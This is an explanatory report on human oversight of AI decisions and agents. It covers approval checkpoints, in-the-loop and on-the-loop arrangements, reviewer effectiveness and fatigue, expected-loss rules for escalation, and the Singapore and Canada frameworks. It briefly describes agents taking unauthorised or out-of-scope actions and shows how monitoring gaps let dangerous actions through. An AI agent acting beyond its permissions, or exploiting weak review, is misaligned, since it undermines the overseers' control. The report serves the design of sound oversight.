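# Human oversight of AI decisions: checkpoints, role boundaries and validation before action

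## What human oversight of an AI decision consists of

Human oversight of AI means that people check, approve, interrupt or correct what an AI system decides or does. Police forces, hospitals, employers and insurers use systems that score people or make decisions about them. Many organisations now also run AI agents, which use tools to carry out tasks in several steps, such as running commands or sending payments. An agent can therefore do damage without anyone acting on its advice. In *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), which announces guidance for companies that use agents, Singapore's digital ministry, MDDI, warns of unauthorised or mistaken actions by systems that can change a customer database or make a payment. It advises companies to define significant checkpoints at which a person must approve. A checkpoint is a defined point at which a process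 stops, or someone examines it, so that a person or program can let it continue, change it or end it. Most of the practical difficulty is in deciding where to put checkpoints and working out what a person can realistically catch at them.

### Output, decision and effect

An insurer might use an AI agent to read claims and propose payments. Each payment then involves an output, a decision and an effect, in that order, though people tend to run them together in ordinary speech. The output is the agent's proposal, such as "pay this garage $800". The decision is a person or a rule committing to the payment. The effect is the money leaving the account.

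Keeping a system's output separate from the human decision is difficult in practice. In 2017 Durham Constabulary, an English police force, introduced HART, a program whose output was a rating of each suspect's risk of reoffending as low, moderate or high. Officers still made the decision about custody or rehabilitation, but they frequently followed the program's recommendation, according to the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy regulator for the EU's own institutions. The EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) treats this as a case of automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's suggestion even when other evidence shows it is wrong. The regulator considers a process effectively automated when a person accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it, an arrangement some scholars call "quasi-automation".

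A person can oversee an AI decision before, during or after its effect. Oversight before the effect is usually an approval step, a checkpoint at which a person accepts or rejects one proposed action. An approval step is one kind of pre-action validation, which is any check, by a person or a program, that an action must pass before it takes effect. During the effect, a person watches the system work and can interrupt it. In post-action review, a person examines what has happened and corrects it where that is still possible, sometimes because an affected person has complained. "Reviewer" here means the person overseeing the decision at any of these stages.

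In the middle position, a person's ability to intervene depends on how long the action takes. A self-driving car takes minutes to complete a journey and can be stopped on the way, but a payment goes through in an instant. A clerk watching the insurer's agent can halt the next payment or the whole run, but not the payment that has just gone out.

### In the loop, on the loop, and neither

The common names for these arrangements refer to a control loop. Human in the loop means that an action takes effect only after a person approves it. An email assistant that drafts a reply and waits for its user to press Send works this way. Human on the loop means that the system acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene, as when a car holds its lane and speed and the driver sits ready to take the wheel. Under full automation nobody approves or watches the individual action. A spam filter moves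 a message to the junk folder, and the recipient may find it a week later or never. (Somebody may still audit the filter, so full automation does not rule out review afterwards.)

Real arrangements mix these. In *Challenges of Human Oversight*, Langer, Dachselt and colleagues report on a 2025 seminar at Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science meetings, where one working group considered a remote overseer responsible for a fleet of self-driving vehicles. The overseer does not watch continuously. The vehicles escalate critical situations to the overseer and make time-critical decisions themselves. Such an overseer is arguably on the loop for the fleet as a whole, in the loop for some of the escalated decisions, and out of the loop for split-second ones.

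The vocabulary of human oversight comes from several fields. Anderson and Fort (2022), in *Human Where?*, traced it to 1950s missile fire-control engineers, who treated the operator as one component of the loop, ideally with a job no more complex than a simple amplifier's. Aviation added the operator who watches automation and takes over from it. By the time Billings (1991) reviewed the field for NASA in *Human-Centered Aircraft Automation*, automation had helped cut airliner crews from three to two, and US accident rates had held level or fallen, but several accidents seemed to arise from the way pilots and automation interacted. In two of them, at Detroit and Dallas, the crews apparently did not check the aircraft's configuration before take-off, and the automatic warning that should have alerted them also failed. Weapons control added the idea of authorisation. Human Rights Watch's *Losing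 Humanity* (2012) classes a robotic weapon as in-the-loop if it can select targets and deliver force only on a human command, and as on-the-loop if an operator can override it. In machine learning, where the phrase "human in the loop" came into regular use in the early 1990s, it means someone who helps train the algorithm. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that all these roles now fall to the ordinary user of an AI agent, who has to prevent harm and authorise consequential actions, and whose responses may also become training data.

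This history has left the terms loosely defined. Anderson and Fort list ten meanings of "human in the loop" alone. The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* define it as the ability of a person to intervene in every decision cycle. That is weaker than a duty to approve every action, since a person could have the ability and never use it. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026), a study of military AI, finds that the phrase generally conveys only some degree of direct human involvement. Anyone reading a policy that promises a human in the loop should therefore check whether the system waits for that person's approval before acting.

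Even a precise label specifies only the person's position in the decision process. Human Rights Watch counted some on-the-loop weapons as fully autonomous, reasoning that supervision can be so limited that the human is out of the loop in practice.

### What the oversight is supposed to achieve

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a framework that grew out of the Dagstuhl seminar, defines human oversight by purpose rather than position. Oversight is a deliberate human activity that aims to sufficiently reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system's operation and output, and they intervene when professional judgement, established criteria or the law call for it. Oversight is effective to the extent that it lowers the likelihood and severity of harm. A signature for every payment would therefore not be enough to show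 that an insurer's oversight is effective. The insurer would have to show that wrong payments were fewer or smaller than they would have been without the signatures.

The framework distinguishes three ways of reducing harm, each harder than the one before.

- Handover: a person takes over when the system fails or reaches the limit of its competence. The insurer's agent meets an illegible invoice and escalates the claim to a clerk. The clerk needs to know enough about the claim to pick it up safely, and the agent needs some mechanism for recognising its own limit. EDPS warns against taking that mechanism for granted, because a system can register high uncertainty and carry on regardless if nobody has built in a rule for deferring.
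- Error detection: the system carries on as if all were well, and the person has to notice that it is wrong and decide whether to override it. Success depends on whether the error is visible at all, whether this person can spot it, and whether the available intervention works.
- Synergy: the person overrides wrong outputs and leaves right ones alone, up to the point where person and system together do better than either would alone. A clerk who catches many bad payments but also blocks a great many good ones has managed error detection and may well have failed at synergy.

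Gaube and colleagues also divide oversight into several layers. A radiologist who corrects an AI-written report on one patient does real-time oversight. A developer who watches the same tool over many patients, notices its accuracy drifting and retrains it does systemic oversight. A hospital compliance officer who uses patient reports to order retraining works in a third layer, which covers legal and contractual duties. EDPS concentrates on the real-time layer, reasoning that this is the last chance to act before an output takes effect. Including the other layers seems better for an organisation designing its own checks, because some faults cannot be seen in a single case. For example, unequal treatment of two groups of claimants may show up only across thousands of payments.

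### Four conditions on the person

Suppose the insurer has a clerk approve or reject the AI's decisions. Whether this does any good depends on the clerk's situation. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) propose that an overseer is effective if and only if they have causal power (they can change the outcome), epistemic access (they know enough about the case), self-control (they are in command of their own attention and actions) and fitting intentions (they want to do the job properly). An approval step can look the same on an organisation chart when any one of these is missing.

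A human overseer lacks causal power when the Reject button has no effect on the decision. For example, the button might record the clerk's objection while the payment still goes out in the evening batch. Sterz and colleagues call such choices pseudo-options and give the example of a malfunctioning stop button. Committees can lack causal power too. In 2020 Ofqual, the British exams regulator, used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had set up an external advisory group, but EDPS notes that the group had no power to change how the algorithm was applied.

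A clerk with a working button may still lack epistemic access, which requires only enough knowledge to recognise the risk and to know which action would reduce it. If the screen shows a payee and an amount but not the claim file, a duplicate payment looks exactly like a proper one. Too little time has much the same effect as too little information. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave experts in psychology and computer science 20 minutes to check an AI's marks on 82 test answers, or under 15 seconds an answer. Participants often tried to check every answer, and found this ineffective and frustrating.

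Sterz and colleagues use "self-control" to mean roughly being in a fit state to act. Severe lack of sleep removes it, and the job itself can too. If watching a fleet of autonomous vehicles is so uneventful that a normal person's mind wanders, the oversight fails however conscientious that person is. With AI agents, the problem is more often repetition. Mitchell and colleagues describe approval fatigue, in which users approve one request after another until they stop paying close attention.

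The last condition, fitting intentions, concerns what the person is trying to do. A clerk whose bonus depends on payments cleared per hour has a reason to press Approve, and Gaube and colleagues say that productivity targets that reward rapid acceptance undermine oversight. A clerk with a vague but sound suspicion may also let a payment through if every rejection requires a written justification and an approval requires none. Sterz and colleagues add conflicting roles, such as a manager who must both hire the candidates who look best and correct unfairness in the system that ranks them.

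On this account, the first three conditions are also what make a person morally responsible for an outcome. If that is right, an insurer cannot fairly blame a clerk for a payment the clerk had no means of stopping.

Sterz and colleagues say they deliberately left the conditions vague, requiring "sufficient" knowledge and "fitting" intentions without specifying how much is enough. Their reasons are that overseeing a factory robot requires different things from overseeing a university admissions tool, and that effectiveness comes in degrees. The conditions are probably most useful for diagnosing why an approval step is failing. Finding out how badly it is failing requires counting errors.

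### Misses, false alarms and the base rate

The usual way to count a reviewer's errors comes from signal detection theory, the study of how people pick out a signal from noise. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies this theory to people who oversee AI. The two kinds of error are misses, where the reviewer lets a wrong action through, and false alarms, where the reviewer stops a right one. The expected number of each depends partly on the reviewer and partly on the base rate, the share of proposed actions that are wrong.

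The insurer can now have some numbers. All of them are invented, and chosen to make the arithmetic easy.

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Payments the agent proposes in an eight-hour day | 1,000 |
| Wrong payments among them | 20 |
| Loss from each wrong payment that goes out | $800 |
| Time for one review | 2 minutes |
| Cost of one review | $2 |
| Share of wrong payments that the reviewer catches | 60% |

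The base rate of wrong payments is 20 in 1,000, or 2%. With no review, the insurer loses 20 × $800 = $16,000 a day. If people review every payment, they catch 12 of the 20 wrong ones, and the 8 they miss cost $6,400. The reviewing takes 2,000 minutes, or a little over 33 hours, which requires more than four people working a full day without a break.

When errors are rare, a reviewer's record is hard to interpret. A clerk who approves 1,000 payments unread is right on 980 of them, which is 98% accuracy, but catches none of the 20 wrong ones. False alarms can also easily outnumber catches. The table gives no false-alarm rate, but if a clerk wrongly stopped 3% of the correct payments, that would be about 29 a day, against 12 wrong payments caught. Roughly seven in ten of the payments this clerk stopped would be correct. Each false alarm leaves a claimant waiting for money and a colleague redoing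 the work.

Two of the figures are simplified. The $800 loss assumes that the insurer recovers none of the money. The 60% catch rate assumes that reviewers perform equally well all day, which approval fatigue makes doubtful. The rate that real reviewers achieve has to be measured by experiment.

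## Choosing which decisions stop for a person

Reviewing all 1,000 payments takes the insurer more than 33 hours of work a day, nearly all of it spent on correct payments. The insurer could avoid most of that work if it knew which payments to review. It can estimate the expected loss from each payment and review those where the loss is large enough, or it can sort payments into categories and review every payment in some categories. Canada and Singapore have published rules based on categories. The expected-loss calculation is worth doing first because it shows what the categories need to approximate.

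### The expected-loss rule

Each payment has a probability p of being wrong. If a wrong payment goes out, the insurer loses L. A reviewer who looks at a wrong payment catches it with probability d, and each review costs c.

Without a review, the expected loss on a payment is p × L. With a review, the insurer pays c, and a wrong payment still goes out if the reviewer misses it, so the expected cost is c + p × (1 − d) × L. The review is the cheaper option when

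p × d × L > c.

In the running example, c is $2, d is 60% and L is $800. A review pays for itself when p is above 2 ÷ (0.6 × 800), which is 0.42%, or one wrong payment in 240. The insurer's average error rate is 2%, so reviewing everything is better than reviewing nothing.

Net savings can be higher still if the errors cluster. Suppose 200 of the payments go to new garages or rest on handwritten invoices, and 9.2% of these are wrong, compared with 0.2% of the other 800. The total is still 20 wrong payments a day, 18.4 in the first group and 1.6 in the second. Reviewing the 200 costs $400 and saves $8,832, while reviewing the 800 costs $1,600 and saves $768.

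| Policy | Hours of review a day | Cost of review | Loss from wrong payments | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review nothing | 0 | $0 | $16,000 | $16,000 |
| Review all 1,000 | 33.3 | $2,000 | $6,400 | $8,400 |
| Review the riskier 200 | 6.7 | $400 | $7,168 | $7,568 |

Reviewing only the riskier group lets through about nine wrong payments a day instead of eight, but it takes a fifth of the work, so one clerk can do it.

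The threshold falls as the possible loss grows. A review is worthwhile for a $20,000 payment if the chance of error is above about 1 in 6,000, but for a $40 payment the chance has to be above 8.3%. The formula leaves out false alarms. If the reviewer wrongly stops 3% of correct payments, and each stop costs $20 in rework and complaints, the average cost of a review rises to about $2.60 and the threshold in the example rises to 0.54%.

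The insurer can count how often the clerk finds a real error, and that rate is the product of p and d, so it may not need to know p and d separately. At $2 a review and $800 a mistake, reviewing a group of payments is worthwhile if the clerk finds a real error more than once in 400 reviews.

### The reject option and learning to defer

C. K. Chow studied this kind of rule for machines that read printed characters. In 1957 he described a recogniser that could decline to name a character, and in 1970 he analysed the trade-off between errors and refusals. Under this "reject option", the machine hands a case to a person when the chance that its best guess is wrong exceeds the cost of handing the case over divided by the cost of an error. For the insurer, that ratio is $2 to $800, or 0.25%. This is lower than 0.42% because Chow's rule counts only a fixed cost for handing a case over and has no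 term for mistakes the person then makes, which amounts to setting d to 1.

The reject option needs calibrated scores. Scores are calibrated if, among the payments to which the system gives a 2% chance of being wrong, about 2% are wrong. The reject option also needs roughly correct cost estimates, but errors in those are usually easier to notice.

Learning to defer, a method that David Madras, Toniann Pitassi and Richard Zemel named in 2018, adds a model of the human. The system trains on past cases that record both the right answer and a human expert's decision, and learns to hand over the cases where the expert is likely to do better. This can change which cases go to a person. Suppose some invoices are so badly scanned that 9.2% of the resulting payments are wrong, but the clerk cannot read them either and catches only 2% of the errors. A review costs $2 and saves only $1.47 on average,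 so the insurer would do better to ask the garage for a new scan.

For this method, the insurer needs records of what its clerks decided on a broad mix of payments, including ones that the agent would normally handle alone. These records go out of date when the staff or the screens change. Turan (2026) notes in *Oversight Has a Capacity* that most work on learning to defer assumes an expert whose ability stays constant. The exceptions Turan cites include FALCON, which models fatigue, and DeCCaF, which limits each person's workload but keeps their error rates fixed.

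Wrong scores do the most damage when they are too low. Suppose a new type of false invoice raises the error rate among the 800 "safe" payments from 0.2% to 1%, but their scores stay the same. The insurer now loses $6,400 a day on these payments. Reviewing them all would cost $1,600 and prevent $3,840 of the losses, but the insurer can't learn this from its reviews because no reviewer sees those payments. It could send the clerk a random 40 of the 800 each day, at a cost of $80. The clerk would then find a wrong payment about every four working days, compared with about every 21 at the old error rate, so the sample would reveal the change, though slowly.

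Inaccurate score levels matter less if the scores still put payments in the right order. An insurer with one clerk can review the 200 highest-scoring payments each day without knowing what any score means in dollars.

Turan's experiment suggests that the scores may help little on hard cases. It tested a guard, a program that decides which of an agent's proposed actions to escalate to a person. Turan wrote 125 actions of the kind a coding agent proposes and labelled 42 as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as actions to block. Fixed rules scored the clear cases, and a language model gave the others a risk score from 0 to 100. The guard lost 1 point for escalating a safe action, 5 for letting through an action that needed approval, and 50 for letting through one that it should have blocked. It lost the fewest points by escalating almost everything. To catch every dangerous action, it had to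 escalate nearly all the safe ones too, and a stronger language model helped only slightly.

The result depends heavily on choices that Turan states openly. The set contains many deliberately ambiguous or disguised actions, and a penalty ratio of 50 to 1 pushes any uncertain guard towards escalation. The result is therefore not a reliable guide to how a guard would perform on ordinary traffic.

A more basic difficulty is that people may disagree about what counts as a wrong action, in which case p has no single true value. Turan had three AI personas (cautious, pragmatic and strict about compliance) label the same 125 actions. Their agreement was 0.52 on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The pragmatic persona labelled 87 actions safe, and the cautious one labelled 45 safe. These raters were language models playing roles, so the figure is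 at best a rough guide to how much human reviewers would disagree. Turan also limits the point to matters of judgement, such as whether an agent may put code on a test server without asking. When it eventually becomes clear who was right, as it does with bank fraud, an organisation can check the person's and the machine's decisions against the outcome and use whichever does better. Most of the insurer's payments seem to be decisions of this kind.

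### Rules based on category

An organisation has to choose by category when it cannot estimate p or cannot express L in money. It has no error record from which to estimate p for a newly installed agent. Some losses fall on people outside the organisation. If an insurer's agent refuses a valid claim, the claimant bears the loss, and the mistake may look like a saving in the insurer's accounts. Requiring a person to review every refusal would send this one to a person, which a rule that counted only the insurer's money would never do.

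Singapore's framework for agents, which the country's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) launched on 22 January 2026, was the first in the world designed specifically for them, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie's *Singapore governance framework for agentic AI launched* (2026). The current version, IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), dates from May and suggests four grounds for requiring a person's approval:

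- The action is high-stakes. IMDA's examples are editing sensitive data, making a final decision in a field such as healthcare or law, and doing something that may create legal liability.
- The action is irreversible, such as permanently deleting data, sending a message or making a payment.
- The behaviour is unusual. An agent might open a database outside its area of work, or choose a delivery route twice as long as the median.
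- The user has asked for approval, for example on purchases above a certain amount.

In the expected-loss rule, high stakes and irreversibility are signs of a large L, and unusual behaviour is a sign of a high p. The user's own limits account for differences in how much risk people will accept.

These categories are broad. IMDA lists payments among irreversible actions, so an insurer that followed the list literally would have a person approve all 1,000 payments, including the 800 for which review costs twice what it saves. Elsewhere, the framework describes a looser arrangement that seems more workable, in which the agent needs approval only at critical steps, such as a payment above a set amount. At the average error rate of 2%, a $2 review is worthwhile for any payment above about $167, so the insurer could start with that limit. The limit should apply to the total for each claim. Otherwise,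 three payments of $400 for one repair would pass under a limit of $1,000.

Reversibility reduces L. If the insurer could recover 90% of each wrong payment, it would lose $80 on each, and the threshold for review would rise from 0.42% to 4.2%, which is higher than its average error rate. But an organisation can easily overestimate how reversible an action is. IMDA points out that a change is hard to undo once it has created an obligation to someone else, such as a contract or a sale.

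IMDA also lists factors that raise the risk of using an agent. Some make a mistake more severe, such as access to sensitive data and the power to change records rather than only read them. Others make a mistake more likely, such as a complex task, freedom to choose the steps, or exposure to untrusted material on the web. An organisation with no error data could use the second group as a crude substitute for p.

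One of IMDA's case studies describes how Dayos, an automation company based in Singapore, used such factors to sort its internal IT requests into tiers before an agent began handling them. Dayos scored each type of request on how bad a mistake would be, whether the company could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent handles about 60% of requests, including password resets, without an engineer, though a reviewer audits a selection every two weeks. For another 30%, such as corrections to the way two systems exchange data, the agent diagnoses the problem and an engineer must approve the fix. The agent does not handle the remaining 10%, which includes security changes and deploying new software.

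The top tier is a useful addition to the choice between reviewing an action and letting it through. An approval step leaves an expected loss of p × (1 − d) × L, so with a 60% catch rate, 40% of the original risk remains. If L is large enough, that remaining loss can exceed anything the organisation gains by using the agent, and it makes sense to keep the agent away from the task. Dayos reports saving $121,000 a year in licence fees. Its case study illustrates the method but gives no error rates for any tier, so it doesn't show how well the tiers work.

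Categories can also differ in how long an approval lasts. Tencent's coding agent CodeBuddy, another of IMDA's cases, can read files without approval. Permission to edit files lasts for one session, while permission to run a shell command can be permanent for that command or project. Permanent approval reduces interruptions, but it extends a person's judgement about one action to later ones they haven't seen. Tencent partly addresses this by checking individual commands as well as their category. If a command resembles an approved one but looks suspicious, perhaps because it now also writes a file, the system requires approval again.

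No list of categories will cover everything an agent might do. IMDA advises organisations to deny an agent's action by default when it is a new kind of action that no approval policy covers, or when the human supervisor cannot be reached.

### Canada's four impact levels

Canada's federal government categorizes whole systems instead of individual actions. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* covers systems that federal departments use in administrative decisions about people and businesses. The directive applies even when an officer makes the final decision, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. Before using a system, a department must complete a questionnaire that assigns it one of four levels.

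The questionnaire is the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*. Its 65 risk questions are worth up to 169 points: 55 for the data the system uses, 52 for its impact on people and the environment, 22 for the project, 17 for the system, 15 for the algorithm and 8 for the type of decision. Another 41 questions, worth up to 77 points, cover what the department has done to reduce the risk. If the department gets at least 80% of those points, it deducts 15% from its risk score. The final risk score, as a percentage of the 169-point maximum, determines the level.

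| Level | Score | Typical impact | Final decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | Little or none; reversible and brief | The system may decide |
| II | 26–50% | Moderate; likely reversible and short-term | The system may decide |
| III | 51–75% | High; difficult to reverse and ongoing | A person must decide |
| IV | 76–100% | Very high; irreversible and perpetual | A person must decide |

The last column follows the directive as it stood before June 2025. At Levels III and IV, the directive also required specific points at which a person intervenes. The system itself needed approval from the department's deputy head at Level III and from the Treasury Board at Level IV. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), a draft of later amendments, kept the dividing line between Levels II and III. Under its proposal, people would take part in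 quality assurance and be able to override the system at the lower levels, and would review its output for accuracy and appropriateness at the higher levels. The government amended the directive on 24 June 2025, and its *Progress on AI in government* lists stronger testing, monitoring and senior accountability among the changes. Under the current tool, human involvement still increases with the level.

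Points for reducing risk can determine whether a person must make the final decision. Suppose a system that assesses benefit claims has a raw score of 90 out of 169 points, or 53%. That puts it at Level III, where a person must make each final decision. If the department has earned 62 of the 77 points for reducing risk, it deducts 15%, and the score falls to 76.5 points, or 45%. The system is now at Level II and may decide by itself. The same deduction can move a system down a level if its raw score is anywhere from 51% to roughly 59%. Some of the points for reducing risk come from measures such as audit trails and an appeals process, which are useful but do not do the same job as an officer who looks at the claim before refusing it.

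Adding up points also allows a low score in one area to offset a high score in another. A system with the maximum for both impact and type of decision, and zero elsewhere, would score 60 points, or 36%, and be rated Level II. No real system is likely to score zero on everything else, but it seems odd that severe impact alone does not require a human decision. Under the instructions, departments also choose the lowest-scoring option when they do not know an answer, which makes a poorly understood system look safer on risk questions.

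Outsiders can check the levels more easily than the expected-loss rule. Departments must publish the results, and a claimant can see why a system received its level. A threshold on a machine's confidence score is much harder to challenge. The drawback of the levels is that every decision within a system gets the same treatment. If a Level II system makes 999 trivial decisions and one that ruins somebody, its level does not mark that one for review. A department could add its own expected-loss rule within the level.

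### Relaxing approval as an agent proves reliable

A rule that suits a new agent may be too strict a year later. Under graduated autonomy, an organisation requires frequent approvals at first and fewer as the agent proves reliable. Dayos allows for this kind of change, saying it will reconsider some of its forbidden tasks as safeguards improve.

It is hard to decide how much evidence to require before removing a review. The insurer's review of a group of payments stops being worthwhile when the clerk finds fewer than one genuine error in 400 reviews. To be 95% confident that the rate is below that, the insurer needs about 1,200 consecutive reviews with no errors found, which it could collect quickly at 1,000 payments a day. For payments of $20,000, however, the break-even rate is one in 10,000, and the same confidence takes about 30,000 clean reviews. An agent can therefore qualify to act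 without review soonest where mistakes cost little, but where they are very expensive, its record may never be long enough to show that review is no longer worthwhile.

A clean record may mean that the agent makes very few mistakes, or that the clerk has stopped looking. IMDA recommends that organisations track how often reviewers reject or change an agent's actions, and warns that a low rate may be a sign of rubber-stamping. If the insurer treats a low rate as proof of reliability, it will remove approvals where its reviewers have been least attentive. Planting known errors among the payments would help to distinguish the two cases. The record also covers only a particular version of the agent, so a new underlying model or new tools should at least partly reset it.

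### The reviewer's limited capacity

So far, d has been a fixed number. With approval fatigue, d falls as reviews accumulate, so each extra review makes the others a little worse. Turan's paper includes a simulation of this effect. The reviewer's reliability r, the chance of catching a dangerous action, depends on ℓ, the number of reviews the person has already handled:

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

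C is the reviewer's capacity. The reviewer catches everything in the first C reviews. Each further review lowers reliability by two percentage points, to a floor of 20%. With a capacity of 25, reliability falls to 60% after 45 reviews and reaches the floor after 65.

Turan ran the 125 coding actions through this model and varied the share that the guard escalated. A dangerous action could get through if the guard didn't escalate it or if the tired reviewer approved it.

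| Reviewer's capacity | Best escalation rate | Dangerous actions let through at the best rate | Dangerous actions let through if the guard escalates everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 reviews | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 reviews | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 reviews | 72% | 22% | 39% |

At every capacity, escalating everything was worse than escalating about two-thirds of the actions. Without fatigue in the model, the best policy for the same actions was to escalate nearly all of them.

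Turan says that this follows from the assumed fatigue curve and is not a finding about real people. Nobody fitted the 2% slope or the 20% floor to data, and experiments would have to test whether reviewers decline in anything like this way. The model also assumes, generously, that a fresh reviewer never errs, and it includes no breaks in which a reviewer might recover. Two-thirds of the actions in the set are dangerous by Turan's labels, compared with 2% of the insurer's payments, so the percentages should not be applied to other settings. The direction of the effect is more believable. If attention runs down with use, reviewing harmless actions leaves less of it for dangerous ones, and c does not include that loss.

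Even mild fatigue could cancel the benefit of reviewing the insurer's 800 low-risk payments, which prevents at most $768 a day in losses. If that extra work lowered the catch rate on the 200 riskier payments from 60% to 50%, the insurer would lose $1,472 on those payments. A fall of just over five percentage points would cancel the $768, before counting the $1,600 that the extra reviews cost. The insurer could hire more clerks so that none gets too tired, or let payments wait until a clerk is rested. If it can do neither, it should rank payments by p × d × L and review only as many from the top as its clerks can check carefully, even if some of the rest would have passed the original test.

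## Checkpoints and supervision during a task of many steps

A reviewer can judge most of the insurer's 1,000 daily payments one at a time, because a mistake in one payment doesn't affect the next. In a longer task, later steps depend on earlier ones. Suppose the agent also settles storm claims, in 30 steps each. It reads the policy, works out what damage the policy covers, collects estimates from builders, drafts a letter to the claimant and schedules the payments. If the agent misreads the policy at step 3, most of the later work is useless, however carefully the agent does it. The insurer therefore has to decide when a person should check the work during the claim.

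| Arrangement | What the person does | What the person can still change |
|---|---|---|
| Plan approval | Reads the agent's plan before work starts | Everything, including the goal and the method |
| Step approval | Accepts or rejects each action before the agent takes it | The next action and what follows, but not the actions already taken |
| Periodic confirmation | Checks the work at intervals | The work since the last check, by having the agent redo it, and everything still to come |
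| Live supervision | Watches, and interrupts if something looks wrong | The current step, if the person notices in time, and everything still to come |
| Review at the end | Checks the finished result | Whether to accept the result or have the agent redo some or all of it |

The last column assumes that the work is still inside the insurer's own systems. Letters and payments are hard to take back, so the steps that send them should usually need approval, however the other steps are supervised.

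Changes are easiest to make at the planning stage, but a person reading a plan can't see the mistakes that the agent will make in carrying it out. In *When Should Users Check?* (2026), Zhou, Roy and colleagues watched eight people use agents for tasks such as booking a hotel and turning invoices into a spreadsheet. The most frequent error was a mismatch between the action the agent listed and the one it took, which can happen even when the plan is correct. In one case the agent listed a click on 4 July as the start date, while the screenshot showed 9 July selected.

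*Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a Microsoft research prototype that combines several of these arrangements in an agent that browses the web and writes code. The user edits and accepts a plan, can pause the agent at any time and take over its browser, and checks the answer at the end. While it works, the agent asks for approval only for some actions, based on whether developers have labelled that type of action as always, maybe or never irreversible. Uploading a file always needs approval, scrolling never does, and a language model decides doubtful cases such as clicking a button.

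### How far apart to put the checks

This example uses invented numbers to show how much time periodic confirmation can save. An agent carries out 30 steps, each of which takes 20 seconds and has a 3% chance of going wrong. A person takes 30 seconds to do a check. If there is a mistake in the work since the last check, the agent redoes all of that work. We assume for now that checks find every error.

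A segment of k steps takes 20k + 30 seconds, including its check. The agent gets all k steps right with probability 0.97^k, so on average it needs 1 ÷ 0.97^k attempts. If the segments are equally long, the expected time for the whole task in seconds is

(30 ÷ k) × (20k + 30) ÷ 0.97^k.

| Planned checks | Steps in each segment | Expected total time | Part spent by the person on checks |
|---|---|---|---|
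| 1 (at the end) | 30 | 1,571 seconds | 75 seconds |
| 2 | 15 | 1,042 seconds | 95 seconds |
| 3 | 10 | 936 seconds | 122 seconds |
| 5 | 6 | 900 seconds | 180 seconds |
| 10 | 3 | 986 seconds | 329 seconds |
| 30 (every step) | 1 | 1,546 seconds | 928 seconds |

If the person checks only at the end, the agent has a 40% chance of getting all 30 steps right, so on average it does the task about two and a half times. If the person checks every step, the agent redoes very little, but the checking takes longer than the agent's work. Five checks are the quickest, though anything from three to ten takes at most 10% longer.

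The best segment length is roughly √(c ÷ (s × e)) steps, where c is the time for a check, s is the time for a step, and e is the error rate per step. Here that is √(30 ÷ (20 × 0.03)), or about seven steps. Because of the square root, an agent that makes a quarter as many mistakes can go only about twice as long between checks. At an error rate of 1% per step, three checks would be quickest, and at 0.1%, a single check at the end would be.

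These results are about total time. If the clerk's time is much scarcer than the agent's, one check at the end looks better, because it takes only 75 seconds of the clerk's time. That figure is probably too low, though, because it is based on a clerk checking 30 steps of work as quickly as one.

The assumption that checks find every error matters even more. Suppose that a check on a faulty segment finds the error only 60% of the time, the catch rate in the payments example, and that nobody notices a missed error later. The finished claim would then be right 40% of the time with no checks, 63% with one check at the end, 68% with five checks and 69% with a check at every step. More frequent checks save a lot of time in this example, but they do little to make up for checks that miss errors.

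### A fuller model of checking and repair

Zhou and colleagues' eight participants mostly followed a cycle of four stages, which the researchers call confirmation, diagnosis, correction and redoing. A participant first compared the result with what they had asked for. If it looked wrong, they went through the steps from the beginning to find the first bad one, then told the agent how to fix it. The agent then redid the work from that step onwards, usually without going back to the start of the segment.

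Zhou and colleagues turned this cycle into a formula. Suppose that the person has verified everything up to step i and will next look at step j. The expected time still to be spent on checking and repair is

T(i, j) = C + P × B(j) + Σ Q(m) × [D(m) + F + R(m, j) + B(m − 1)].

C is the time the person takes to confirm the result at step j, and P is the probability that all the steps since i are right. B(j) is the lowest expected time from step j to the end of the task. The sum covers each step m from i + 1 to j, and Q(m) is the probability that the first error occurred at step m. If the first error was at step m, the person spends D(m) inspecting the steps up to m and F explaining the correction. The agent then spends R(m, j) redoing steps m to j, and the process continues from step m − 1, the last one known to be right.

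A program can find the best schedule by working backwards from the last step, which always has a check after it. For each earlier step, the program compares every possible position for the next check and keeps the one with the lowest expected time. The method allows steps to have different error rates. When the researchers made four steps in the middle of a 16-step task less reliable, the program put more checks there. When all steps were equally reliable, the program put checks at nearly every step for an agent that got 70% or fewer of its steps right, and kept only the check at the end for one that got 99% right.

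The researchers tested the schedules on 48 people, who supervised a simulated agent as it filled a shopping cart, edited an image and played the cooking game Overcooked. Each participant did each task once with the model's checks and once with a single check at the end. The model's checks reduced the average time from 264.7 to 228.9 seconds (13.54%), and 39 of the 48 participants (81%) preferred them. Each confirmation also took 38% less time on average because there was less work to review.

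The time saved by intermediate checks depended heavily on where the agent went wrong. The checks cut task time by about 29% when the error came early and about 2% when it came in the middle, but made the task 4.5% slower when it came late. Every pair of trials in the main comparison contained an error, but at the accuracy rates the researchers assumed, about a third of tasks would have had none. Extra checks only add time to those tasks, so the average saving in ordinary use would probably be below 13.54%.

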